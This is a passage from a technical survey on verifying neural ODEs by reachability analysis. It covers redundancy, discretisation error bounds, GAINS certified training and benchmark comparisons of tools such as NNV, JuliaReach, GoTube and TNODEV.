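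Reachability can be hard to compute even with few state variables. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies whether a discretised trajectory of a piecewise linear neural ODE with five state variables ever enters a target set. With a limit on the number of time steps, the problem is NP-complete, or harder still if the limit can be exponentially large. Without a limit, no algorithm can decide it. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse.

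### Three models of the same cars

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also analysed an adaptive cruise control system, in which a network keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. They kept the controller the same and changed only the model of the two cars, known as the plant.

| Plant model | Analysis time |
|---|---|
| Original equations | 14.9 s |
| Learned linear neural ODE | 0.86 s |
| Learned nonlinear neural ODE | 998.7 s |

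NNV proved all three versions safe. The reachable sets were similar, though the original equations gave the smallest and the linear model gave the largest.

Neuron count alone is a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. The linear model has 20 hidden neurons and about twice as many weights and biases as the nonlinear model, which has 10 tanh neurons followed by 4 more. Analyzing the linear model was still over 1,100 times as fast, because linear layers multiply out to a single matrix however many neurons they contain.

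The nonlinear model took 67 times as long as the original equations, but this doesn't measure the effect of overparameterisation, because the network has only 14 neurons and there was no smaller tanh network to compare it with. The experiment also didn't certify a bound on the error between the learned plants and the original equations, so a proof for a learned plant doesn't apply to the original.

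### How redundancy loosens the bounds

A small example shows how extra neurons can hurt even when they do not change the function. The neural ODE x' = −x needs a single weight of −1. For states between 0.4 and 0.6, the same function can also come from a network with three hidden layers, each with two ReLU units a and b:

- In the first layer, both units receive x.
- In the second and third layers, a receives 2a − b and b receives 2b − a, using the previous layer's outputs.
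- The network returns −a.

Both units output x in every layer, because 2x − x = x. But interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it cannot use the fact that a and b are equal.

| Quantity | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| a in the first layer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| a in the second layer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| a in the third layer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 1.4 |
| Output | −0.6 to −0.4 | −1.4 to 0 |

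The output bound is seven times too wide. In the third layer, the bound on each unit's input includes negative numbers, so the tool can no longer verify that the unit is always on.

Zonotopes and star sets give the exact answer here because they record that a and b depend on the same x. They lose precision when a unit may be on or off. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) as 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with a separate unit for each term. The output's true range is 0 to 1.

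| Representation | One unit | Two redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1.5 |
| Star set (approximate) | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |

A zonotope or an approximate star set gives each unit its own coefficient for the approximation error. Even when two units have identical errors, the tool lets those errors vary independently, so it over-approximates the reachable set. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) gives the accumulation of this kind of over-approximation as the reason most reachability-based methods scale poorly to large networks with many inputs.

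Taylor models have a similar weakness because their error intervals do not cancel the way their polynomial parts do. For example, if a and b each have an error of up to e, then 2a − b has an error of up to 3e. If every layer triples the incoming error and adds e of its own, the total is 13e after three layers and 364e after six.

The polynomials also grow with depth. Approximating each tanh in three successive layers by a cubic gives a polynomial of degree 27, which has 406 coefficients in two variables, compared with 10 for a single cubic. A tool can truncate this polynomial to degree 3, but it must then add a bound on the removed terms to the error interval. DiffReach therefore uses CROWN instead of passing Taylor models through the network layer by layer. CROWN's backward pass can combine terms such as 2x − x before bounding them.

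Redundancy also loosens the bounds on the derivatives. In the −x network, the two matrices between the hidden layers each have norm 3 in the maximum norm, and the input and output layers have norm 1, so the product gives a Lipschitz bound of 9. The true constant is 1. With a disturbance of size ε, the bound of 9 allows a deviation of 900ε after one unit of time, whereas the true logarithmic norm of −1 gives 0.63ε. Multiplying out the Jacobian with the interval bounds above gives a slope range of −1 to 0 because of the uncertain third layer. The logarithmic-norm bound is then 0, which gives a deviation bound of ε.

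In ReLU networks, extra units can also add regions. Two units with slightly different boundaries can create a thin region between them. Exact copies of a unit add no regions, but training rarely produces them. With two state variables, one layer of 10 units can create up to 56 regions and one of 100 units up to 5,051. With five, the limits are 638 and about 79 million. Trained networks stay far below these limits, but each extra region adds work for the solver.

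### Replacing a three-layer network

If a network is larger than necessary, an engineer can replace it with a smaller one and certify a bound on the difference between them. Edwards and colleagues tried this on NODE1, a neural ODE with three hidden layers of tanh neurons that they trained on data from a two-variable system. They computed reach tubes over one second. The table gives averages over ten runs for the replacements, with the error bound summed over both coordinates.

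| Network | Hidden neurons | Error bound | Training | Certification | Reach tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, tanh | three layers | none | none | none | 205 s | 205 s |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 0.20 | 26.4 s | 23.3 s | 76.8 s | 126.5 s |
| Affine (ReLU) | 5 | 0.20 | 4.2 s | 13.6 s | 0.04 s | 17.9 s |
| Constant | 20 | 1.83 | 7.6 s | 60.2 s | 1.6 s | 70.0 s |

The slowest sigmoid run took 138 seconds in total. The ReLU replacement was 11 times as fast as the original when training and certification time is included, and about 5,000 times as fast for computing the reach tube alone.

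The experiment does not show how much of this gain comes from removing redundancy. Edwards and colleagues say neural ODEs trained on data are "likely" overparameterised, but they did not test whether a smaller network would fit the data equally well. A network with 3 neurons can reproduce NODE1 to within 0.20, which suggests some redundancy, but the larger network may have captured details smaller than this tolerance.

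The ReLU result also involves a different solver. SpaceEx analysed linear equations in a few regions, while Flow\* analysed the original tanh network. The sigmoid replacement is the fairer comparison because it uses Flow\* with the same settings, and it reduced the time to compute the tube by a factor of only 2.7.

Edwards and colleagues checked no safety property, so it is also unclear whether the faster tubes are precise enough to be useful. If the error is 0.1 in each coordinate and neighbouring trajectories neither converge nor separate, the disturbance widens the tube by about 0.1 in each direction over one second. A system that stays only 0.05 away from a bad state would be safe, but the abstraction could not prove it.

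The replacement also adds a disturbance, which limits the choice of tools. GoTube and NNV could have analysed the original NODE1. Flow\* may be a slow baseline for tanh networks, since it timed out on the nonlinear spiral, which NNV solved in under a minute. A specialised tool might therefore have analysed the original in less than 205 seconds, which would make the gain smaller.

### Pruning and merging neurons

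Several methods shrink a network or make it easier to analyse, but most of the evidence comes from classifiers. None of the studies below measures how much these methods speed up a reachability tool on a neural ODE.

Pruning removes connections or whole neurons, often those with the smallest weights. Pham and colleagues used pruning to search for small image changes that make a classifier fail. They ran the search on a pruned copy and tested each candidate on the original network. This gave better solutions within the time limit, especially when they skipped the retraining that normally follows pruning. However, a failed search on the pruned copy proves nothing about the original.

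Whether a pruned and retrained network can replace the original in a neural ODE depends on the model's purpose. If an engineer learned the model from data, the pruned network can become the new model, since the large network had no guarantee of matching the physical system either. If the proof must cover a particular large network or a known equation, the engineer has to certify a bound on the difference between it and the pruned network, and include that difference as an added disturbance.

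Some ways of reducing a network preserve a guarantee. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes or merges ReLU neurons that are always on or always off for the given inputs, without changing the output. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer and colleagues (2026) remove always-on neurons from an optimisation-based test of classifiers. When these neurons clearly outnumbered those that could be either on or off, this cut computing time by more than 40% to more than 60%, depending on the method, but the bound was somewhat looser. In a neural ODE the set of states moves, so a reduction remains valid only if the neurons involved stay on or off along the whole tube. Otherwise, the tool has to repeat the reduction as it goes.

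Another option is to merge neurons that behave alike. *DeepAbstract* (2020) keeps one of two similar neurons and adds the other's outgoing weight to its own. In the −x network, this turns the weights 2 and −1 into a single weight of 1, and the interval bounds become exact. When the neurons are only approximately equal, *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) adds an interval that covers the error, so a proof for the small network also holds for the original. Inside a neural ODE, that error is another abstraction error, so a sound reduction again gives a system of the form x' = N(x) + d.

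### Networks that pull trajectories together

An engineer can also keep the network the same size and train it so that neighbouring trajectories converge. This makes the logarithmic norm negative and limits the effect of a disturbance.

In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) add a penalty to the training loss whenever the largest eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ exceeds −ρ at a training state, where J is the Jacobian and ρ is a chosen positive number. Because J takes a lot of computation, they also derive a penalty on the weights of single-layer neural ODEs that takes less. On images of handwritten digits with mild random noise, the weight penalty raised accuracy from 65% to 94%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 98%. They did not compute reachable sets.

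A penalty encourages convergence but does not guarantee it. Zakwan and colleagues also prove that the eigenvalue condition holds at every state if the weights satisfy a certain inequality. They give the rate of convergence as ρ, but the condition implies only a logarithmic norm of at most −ρ/2, so a disturbance of size ε moves the state by at most 2ε/ρ. The inequality requires every activation slope to stay above a fixed positive number, which rules out ReLU and tanh. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) derives conditions on the weights for networks with several layers as well.

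Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, build the property into the network. They write the neural ODE as

x' = −γx + φ(x),

where φ is a network whose Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is at most γ. Trajectories then never separate in that norm, and every Lipschitz system with this property can take this form. Checking it takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once. Kuang and Lin also choose activations for which the product of the layer norms tends to be a tight bound.

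This form suits abstraction error because Mathiesen and colleagues certify ε in the same norm. The disturbance can move the state by at most εt, with no extra factor for the number of variables. If the Lipschitz constant of φ is at most γ − c for some positive c, the deviation never exceeds ε/c.

However, many stable systems do not have this property. Kuang and Lin prove that a two-variable linear system with eigenvalues α ± βi can have it only if |β| < −α, meaning that the system decays faster than it rotates. This holds even if the coordinates are reweighted. The damped oscillator x' = −cx + y, y' = −x − cy has eigenvalues −c ± i, so it can have the property only if c > 1. The boxes of an interval method stay bounded under exactly the same condition. For an oscillator with weaker damping, a network of this form would need a large ε to cover the mismatch.

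### Training for narrow reach tubes

DiffReach trains a network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the total width of the computed reachable sets (*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*). Gradient descent can reduce this penalty because the whole reachability computation is differentiable. Training starts with short time horizons and lengthens them gradually, since tubes computed early in training can otherwise become so large that training is unstable. On a robot that pushes an object and on a drone, the resulting networks, some of which were discretised models, had much tighter reachable sets and only slightly worse accuracy.

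Reachable sets remained hard to bound tightly over long horizons in continuous time. For a network that controls the drone, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of sampled trajectories at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These figures exclude the 42% of cases in which the volume became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts lowered the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of cases with infinite volume to 24%.

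The penalty covers only uncertain initial states. For a neural abstraction, one could fix ε in advance, penalise the width of the tube for x' = N(x) + d, and certify the bound after training. However, a network that gives narrower tubes may follow the original system less closely and fail the certification.

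## Verifying a discretised version of the neural ODE

Verifiers for ordinary networks scale to large networks but do not naturally handle continuous time. A numerical solver replaces the continuous motion with a finite number of steps. Each step evaluates N a few times and adds up the results, so with fixed step sizes the whole computation is an ordinary feedforward network that these verifiers can handle. A proof about this network applies to the solver's output, and extending it to the true solution requires a bound on the solver's error.

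### One Euler step as a residual block

Euler's method, the simplest solver, moves the state in a straight line at its current rate. A step of length h takes x to x + hN(x), and for h = 1 this is a residual block, x + N(x). *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the difference between this block's output and the neural ODE's state at time 1.

Along a solution of x' = N(x), the chain rule gives x'' = J(x)N(x), where J is the Jacobian of N. Taylor's theorem then gives

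Φ(1, u) = u + N(u) + e(u), e(u) = ½J(x(t\*))N(x(t\*)),

for some unknown time t\* between 0 and 1. To cover every possible t\*, Sayed and colleagues compute a reach tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to 1 and enclose the values of ½J(x)N(x) over the whole tube in a set E.

Strictly, a single t\* exists only for systems with one variable. In the rotating system, ½J(x)N(x) equals −x/2, which has length 0.5 everywhere on the trajectory from (1, 0). But the Euler step ends at (1, −1) and the true state at (0.540, −0.841), so the error has length 0.486. The true error is a weighted average of the values of ½J(x)N(x), so any convex set that contains them also contains the error. Sayed and colleagues use a box that contains these values in their experiments, so the result is sound.

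### Transferring a proof in either direction

To prove a property of the neural ODE, the method computes the residual block's output set with a network verifier and takes its Minkowski sum with the error set E. The method can also prove a property of the residual block by starting from the neural ODE's reachable set and adding −E, the errors in E with their signs reversed.

The one-neuron network N(x) = −tanh(x), with initial states between 0.4 and 0.6, illustrates both directions. Its reach tube runs from 0.151 to 0.6, and on this range the error lies between 0.073 and 0.191.

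| Model | Exact outputs | Set obtained from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE at time 1 | 0.151 to 0.232 | 0.093 to 0.254 |
| Residual block | 0.020 to 0.063 | −0.041 to 0.159 |

The two exact ranges don't overlap, so a verifier could correctly prove that the block's output stays below 0.1 even though every solution of the neural ODE ends above 0.15.

Sayed and colleagues tested the method on the five-variable fixed-point attractor, using CORA for all the set computations. The error was at most 0.064 in any coordinate. For comparison, they adapted an earlier bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022), which multiplies the largest error by (e^L − 1)/L. With L = 3.62, this gives 0.64. The new error box is about 16 million times smaller in volume, or about 28 times narrower per coordinate on average.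 Using the new bound, they proved in both directions that the first two variables end in a given safe box, while both proofs failed with the earlier bound.

The comparison makes the new bound look somewhat better than it should. The factor (e^L − 1)/L accounts for errors that enter early and grow in later layers, which a single-block network does not have.

The method also saves less work than it appears to, because both directions begin with a reach tube of the neural ODE, which already contains the states at time 1. Transferring a proof from the residual block to the neural ODE therefore helps mainly when the tube is too loose to prove the property directly but tight enough to give a small E. Sayed and colleagues report no computing times, so their experiment does not show whether the indirect proof is faster.

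Their analysis assumes smooth activations, though they note that bounded derivatives would be enough, which would admit ReLU. It covers only a single block and time 1. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, plans to extend the framework to recurrent and convolutional networks.

### More steps make a deeper network

Splitting the time into more Euler steps brings the residual network closer to the neural ODE, and higher-order methods such as Runge–Kutta can give tighter bounds, as *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) notes. But every step adds another copy of N to the network the tool must verify.

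A verifier can analyse all the copies together or one at a time. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) studies the first approach, which avoids the wrapping effect between steps. For the rotating square, after 63 Euler steps of 0.1, just over a full turn, the exact output of the discretised system is a square of side 0.137. If a tool instead analyses one copy at a time and puts an upright box around the set after each step, the side grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and reaches 40.5.

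The exact output is still wrong for the differential equation. Each Euler step moves the state slightly outwards, so the centre of the square ends near (1.37, 0) instead of (1, 0), and the computed square does not overlap the true one.

Analysing all steps together takes more computation than analysing them one at a time. *Certified but Private* (2026) gives the running time of CROWN as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. Fifty times as many steps would therefore take about 2,500 times as long in one pass, but only 50 times as long step by step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) describes the same problem for recurrent networks, which researchers could unroll only for small networks and few steps. As a compromise, *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) unrolls a few steps at a time and puts a box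 around the result before continuing.

For discrete-time models, DiffReach also computes reachable sets one step at a time, but it passes linear dependencies between the variables to the next step instead of a plain box. In a 10-step test on a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, applying CROWN to all steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast (*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*). Part of the speed difference may come from the software rather than the method.

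### Adaptive solvers and GAINS

Many neural ODEs use adaptive solvers, which choose each step size from an estimate of the current error. The step sizes then depend on the input. A set of inputs generally leads to a continuous range of step sizes, so no single feedforward network describes all these computations.

Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, addressed this with a framework called GAINS. They restricted the solver so that it can only multiply its step size by a fixed integer α, keep it, or divide it by α. The solver computes each step with two methods of different accuracy and divides the difference between the results by the user's tolerance to get a number δ. For a method of order p:

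- If δ ≤ α^(−p), the solver accepts the step and makes the next one α times as long.
- If α^(−p) < δ ≤ 1, it accepts the step and keeps the step size.
- If δ > 1, it rejects the step and tries again with a step α times shorter.

The experiments used α = 2. The restricted solver needs at most about α times as many steps as an ordinary adaptive solver, if the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of α at once.

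A set of inputs now leads to finitely many sequences of steps, but their number still grows exponentially with the integration time T. GAINS therefore builds a graph whose nodes are pairs (t, h) of time and step size. For example, suppose the solver starts at (0, ½) and the bounds on δ allow it either to accept the step and keep the step size, or to reject the step and halve the step size. The graph then gets the nodes (½, ½) and (0, ¼). When two sequences reach the same node, GAINS merges their states into one box that contains both. The number of solver steps to analyse then grows as T² log² T instead of exponentially.

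GAINS tightens the initial bounds from the boxes by passing linear bounds backwards through the graph, from the final node to the input. When several paths meet at a node, they may give different upper bounds u₁ and u₂ for the same quantity. GAINS needs a single linear bound above both, so it writes their maximum as u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁) and applies the usual linear bound for a ReLU unit. Merging bounds by linear programming was more precise in up to 75 dimensions but took around 100,000 times as long. GAINS has to solve hundreds of these merging problems for each input, in up to 512 dimensions.

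### What GAINS achieved in 2023

Zeqiri and colleagues trained image classifiers with two convolutional layers and one nonlinear neural ODE block. GAINS can also bound the outputs during training, so gradient descent can optimise for networks that are easier to certify. Training follows only a few paths through the graph to save time. The table gives the results for the first 1,000 MNIST test images, averaged over three runs. The perturbation is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

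| Training method | Accuracy, unchanged images | Certified, 0.1 | Certified, 0.15 | Certified, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAINS, perturbation 0.11 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, perturbation 0.22 | 91.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% | 79.7% |

A perturbation of 0.1 is about 13 times as large as the one in NNV's MNIST tests, where the blocks were linear. But GAINS could certify only networks that had been trained with it. Networks trained on attacked images withstood the strongest attack tried at 0.1 in 95.4% of cases, yet GAINS certified none of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, GAINS training gave 62.5% certified accuracy at 0.1 but lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 75.1%.

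The second test used PHYSIO-NET, a set of 8,000 records from intensive care patients. The model had to predict a patient's last measurements without seeing the data from the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. A prediction counted as certified if no perturbation of the inputs could raise its error by more than 10% plus 0.01. For the 24-hour gap and perturbations of 0.1, the share of certified predictions rose from 0% with standard training to 89.4% with the stronger GAINS training, while the average prediction error rose only from 0.512 to 0.537. The loss of accuracy was largest for the 6-hour gap. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that the longer input records for this gap add more steps, each with its own approximation error.

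No later tool appears to build on the trajectory graph. The table of neural ODE tools in the 2026 TNODEV paper by Sayed and colleagues includes the Euler bound but not GAINS. DiffReach and newer versions of CROWN can analyse larger discretised models, but their published examples use fixed time steps.

### The solver's output or the true solution

GAINS certifies the output of one particular solver with particular settings, whereas NNV and Flow\* enclose the solutions of the differential equation itself. Neither kind of proof implies the other. Zeqiri and colleagues criticise earlier verification work for ignoring the solver, and show that small input changes can alter its behaviour. At a perturbation of 0.1, they changed the sequence of step sizes for 98.9% of images under standard training, and for 65% to 73% under GAINS training.

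For a classifier, the solver's output is usually the right thing to certify, because the deployed program uses it. *ResNet After All* finds that if training uses steps that are too coarse, switching to an equally or more accurate solver can sharply reduce the model's accuracy. Such a network has learned to work with its solver's errors, so the true solution may give worse predictions.

The soundness proof for neural abstractions by Abate and colleagues involves no solver, so a neural abstraction needs the true solutions. A proof about a discretised version therefore has to include the discretisation error.

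The solver's own error estimate, δ, does not bound the true error, because it measures only the difference between two approximate results, and both can be wrong. GAINS used a tolerance of 0.005 for δ. Proving an error bound for a high-order method requires bounds on high derivatives of N, which do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network. Euler's method is less accurate, but its error is easier to bound.

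### Adding errors at the end or at every step

In the one-step method, the discretisation error enters once, at the end, so an error of 0.064 widens the final set by 0.064. If a disturbance of the same size acts throughout the motion, its effect can grow over time. For the fixed-point attractor, the Lipschitz bound on this effect at time 1 is 0.064(e^L − 1)/L = 0.64, the same figure as in the older method. Applying the one-step method to a neural abstraction therefore requires adding both E and a separate set for the accumulated effect of ε. Adding a ball of radius ε at the end is not sound in general.

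With several Euler steps, the discretisation error also enters repeatedly. Suppose N has Lipschitz constant L and never exceeds size V on the region that the trajectories visit. During a step of length h, the disturbance itself moves the state by at most hε. The state moves by at most (V + ε)s in time s, so N changes by at most L(V + ε)s. Integrating this over the step and adding the disturbance gives a total error of at most

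q = hε + ½L(V + ε)h².

This holds even if d(t) jumps, when the second derivative in the Taylor formula does not exist. The true state after each step then satisfies

x_(k+1) = x_k + hN(x_k) + w_k, ‖w_k‖ ≤ q.

For N(x) = −tanh(x) with states between 0.4 and 0.6, ε = 0.05 and h = 0.1, q is 0.0076, of which the disturbance directly contributes 0.005. The set after one step is [0.354, 0.554], while the exact set is [0.359, 0.553].

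Without d, the discretisation error acts like a disturbance of size ½LVh. For the rotating system at distance 1 from the origin, this is 0.05 when h = 0.1, which is five times the disturbance of 0.01 used earlier. Reducing it to 0.001 requires steps of 0.002, so a full turn needs about 3,140 copies of N.

### Disturbances as extra network inputs

A verifier can treat each w_k as an extra input to the unrolled network, because w_k only has to represent the disturbance's total effect during one step, and q already covers the disturbance's timing. If the bounds use the maximum norm, each w_k lies in a box, which is the type of input set that α,β-CROWN accepts.

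In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the same construction for planning. Their network takes one control input for each time step and returns the total cost, and the verifier searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. With disturbances in place of control inputs, it would search for the sequence that brings the state closest to the unsafe set. They also compute reachable sets for models of the form x + 0.1·N(x), but not with a disturbance at every step.

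Giving each time step its own disturbance input lets the verifier find damaging sequences of disturbances. The oscillator that starts at rest has 314 force inputs, one for each step of 0.1. If each step uses the exact linear solution with a constant force, the final position is a linear function of these inputs. The verifier can maximise the final position by setting each input to ε or −ε according to the sign of its coefficient. This recovers the worst-case force found earlier, though the verifier must still add the timing error within each step.

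Including the disturbances raises the number of inputs from n to n + Kn, where n is the number of variables and K is the number of steps. For linear bounds, this mainly means more coefficients to store and compute. Splitting the input set, which α,β-CROWN does to tighten inconclusive bounds, becomes much harder. A two-variable system with 63 steps has 128 inputs, and halving the range of each would give about 3 × 10³⁸ pieces, compared with 4 for the initial state alone. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. Their preferred splitting rule, which resembles TNODEV's sensitivity rule, avoids inputs that have little effect on the bound. However, a disturbance's effect may be spread almost evenly over many steps, leaving no small group of inputs to split.

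## How the tools compare

An engineer who has certified an error bound ε can use either specialised neural ODE tools, which have no input for the disturbance d(t), or general solvers, most of which accept d(t) but work best on short formulas. The table gives the year of the latest release or test used for each row. The last column gives the number of state variables in the largest nonlinear neural ODE that each tool has analysed in the tests covered so far.

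| Tool | Guarantee | Sets | Can the method handle d(t)? | Does the interface accept it? | Does it split the initial set? | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoTube (2022) | statistical | balls | only with a new algorithm | no | no | 12 |
| NNV3 (2026) | deterministic | zonotopes; star sets for linear blocks | yes, through CORA | no | no | 12 |
| TNODEV (2026) | deterministic, except for solver error | boxes | yes | no | yes | 12 |
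| CORA (2026) | deterministic, except for rounding | zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes | yes | yes | not automatically | 12 |
| JuliaReach (2026) | deterministic | Taylor models | yes, as in Flow\* | only as constants | not tested | 12 |
| Flow\* (2023) | deterministic | Taylor models | yes | yes | not tested | 4 |
| SpaceEx (2023) | deterministic | convex sets | yes, for linear pieces | yes | not tested | at least 4 |
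| Ariadne (2026) | deterministic | Taylor models | yes, without mode switches | yes | not tested | none |
| immrax (2025) | deterministic, except for solver error | boxes, polytopes | yes | yes | yes | none; 4 with a network controller |

General solvers have no separate interface for neural ODEs, so for them the fifth column refers to the usual input for differential equations.

None of the three specialised tools accepts a bounded disturbance, and none appears to have added support for one since 2023. A June 2026 inventory of ten tools and techniques by Sayed and colleagues does not mention disturbances. DiffReach, also from 2026, covers only uncertain initial states.

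Every 12 in the last column comes from CartPole, which is only partly a neural network. Four of its 12 variables follow the physics of a cart and pole, and the other eight are the states of the network that controls them.

The five-variable fixed-point attractor is also easier than it sounds. As Sayed and colleagues define it, the first two variables y and the last three z obey

y' = A tanh(z) − 10⁻⁶y, z' = BA tanh(z) − 10⁻⁶z,

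where A and B are fixed matrices. The difference z − By therefore changes only through the tiny 10⁻⁶ terms, by about 0.001% in 10 seconds, so each trajectory stays almost exactly in a two-dimensional plane. Abstraction error could push the state out of that plane in the other three directions, which a test without a disturbance never checks.

### Four tools in 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE, the neural ODE extension of NNV, with three other tools. All the systems were undisturbed, and each run was limited to two hours. The table gives some of the run times in seconds.

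| System | Variables | Time horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, linear | 2 | 10 s | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Spiral, nonlinear | 2 | 10 s | timed out | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 0.5 s | timed out | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 10 s | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| CartPole | 12 | 0.1 s | timed out | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
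| CartPole | 12 | 2 s | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

JuliaReach has been called the fastest tool overall, although NNVODE was nearly four times as fast on the longer attractor run. On the 2-second CartPole problem, JuliaReach was 24 times as fast as NNVODE and 86 times as fast as GoTube. JuliaReach also computed the smallest reachable sets on every system except the linear spiral.

Flow\* timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE, but this reflects its settings more than a limitation of Taylor models, which JuliaReach also uses. For the 2-second CartPole run, JuliaReach used polynomials of degree 1 in the state, which have 13 coefficients in 12 variables. Flow\* used degree 8, which allows up to 125,970 coefficients. A lower degree might have let Flow\* finish. It finished on the three-layer tanh network that Edwards and colleagues replaced, but only for a 1-second horizon.

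GoTube may also be faster than these times suggest, because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list a desktop computer as their hardware and mention no graphics processor.

JuliaReach's speed is of limited use for a neural abstraction because the tool cannot handle time-varying disturbances. An engineer could still run it on x' = N(x) and then widen the reachable tube to account for the disturbance.

### Two verdicts on GoTube

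Gruenbacher and colleagues found that GoTube produced much smaller tubes than the other tools tested, especially over long horizons. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that GoTube's tubes were the largest in most cases, and increasingly so on more complex models. Both findings can be right because the studies differed in several ways.

One difference is tuning. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who acknowledge that they were not experts in every tool, set GoTube's tolerance τ to 1.5, so each ball's radius was 50% larger than the largest distance in the sample. In 12 dimensions, that alone multiplies the volume by about 130. A tolerance of 1.1 would have made the balls about 27% narrower but required more samples.

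The studies also used different time horizons and compared different sets of tools. GoTube's clearest successes were on runs of 10 seconds or more, but the 2022 comparison ran CartPole for only 2 seconds, which both JuliaReach and NNVODE completed. Gruenbacher and colleagues had not tested GoTube against either tool.

The shape of the reachable sets also affects how tightly a tool can enclose them. In the earlier linear example, the initial ball becomes a long, thin ellipse. The smallest upright box around the ellipse has 1.3 times its area. GoTube's ball has 8.9 times the ellipse's area with τ = 1.1 and 16.6 times with τ = 1.5, because the ball must be at least as wide in every direction as the ellipse is in its longest one.

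Measuring by volume favours balls over boxes in high dimensions. A 12-dimensional ball has only about 1/3,000 of the volume of the smallest box around it, although both have the same width in every coordinate. Gruenbacher and colleagues reported volumes, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared two-dimensional plots, where a disc and the square around it look almost equally large.

The initial sets may not have matched either. GoTube starts from a ball, and the other tools start from a box. In 12 dimensions, a ball that contains the whole box needs a radius 3.5 times the box's half-width. If the radius equals the half-width instead, GoTube analyses a smaller set of initial states than the other tools. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give a single number for the initial uncertainty, so it is unclear which radius they used.

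Finally, GoTube's guarantee is only statistical, so a smaller ball would not have been a strictly better result.

### Boxes, star sets and zonotopes in 2026

Sayed and colleagues compared a single call of TNODEV without splitting to NNV 2.0 and CORA. They measured the size of each final set as the side length of a cube with the same volume.

| Tool | Spiral, size | Spiral, time | Attractor, size | Attractor, time |
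|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 s | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 s | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
| CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 s | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

On the nonlinear spiral, TNODEV was 14 times as fast as NNV 2.0 and 83 times as fast as CORA, but its reachable set was about four times as wide. On the attractor, it was 7 times as fast as NNV 2.0 and 39 times as fast as CORA, and its reachable set was smaller than NNV 2.0's. Boxes suit the attractor better because its reachable set does not rotate.

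TNODEV's speed advantage may be much smaller in practice. The tool starts with a rough tube from CORA, and 0.30 seconds seems too short to include computing one unless the settings were very coarse. In the same paper's verification runs, two more calls added 4.8 seconds on the spiral and eight more added 19.3 seconds on the attractor, or about 2.4 seconds per call in both cases. This estimate is rough because the runs used different splitting rules, but it would make TNODEV less than twice as fast as NNV 2.0 on the spiral and slightly slower on the attractor.

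NNV uses CORA for nonlinear blocks, so comparing the two tools reveals little about their methods, and the sixfold difference in time probably comes from the settings. The sizes aren't directly comparable either, because Sayed and colleagues used the exact volume of CORA's zonotope but the volume of a box around NNV's set. For a square turned by 45 degrees, the box would score 41% higher than the square. CORA's 8% lead on the spiral could therefore come entirely from the difference in measurement.

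A second test used classifiers for handwritten digits. The tools had to determine whether the predicted digit could change if every pixel changed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| State variables in the block | Tool | Images certified, of 50 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.8 s |
| 676 | TNODEV, fast mode | 29 | 2.2 s |
| 1,690 | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 s |
| 1,690 | TNODEV, fast mode | 30 | 0.83 s |

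TNODEV also has a slower mode that uses linear programs to compute tighter bounds on the block's input. It took 23 and 36 seconds per image but certified no more images, so the loss of precision comes from the block itself. Replacing the exact output set with a box made the total width about seven to eight times that of the input box. When the pixels could change by 1 instead of 0.5, TNODEV certified only one image in 50 on each network.

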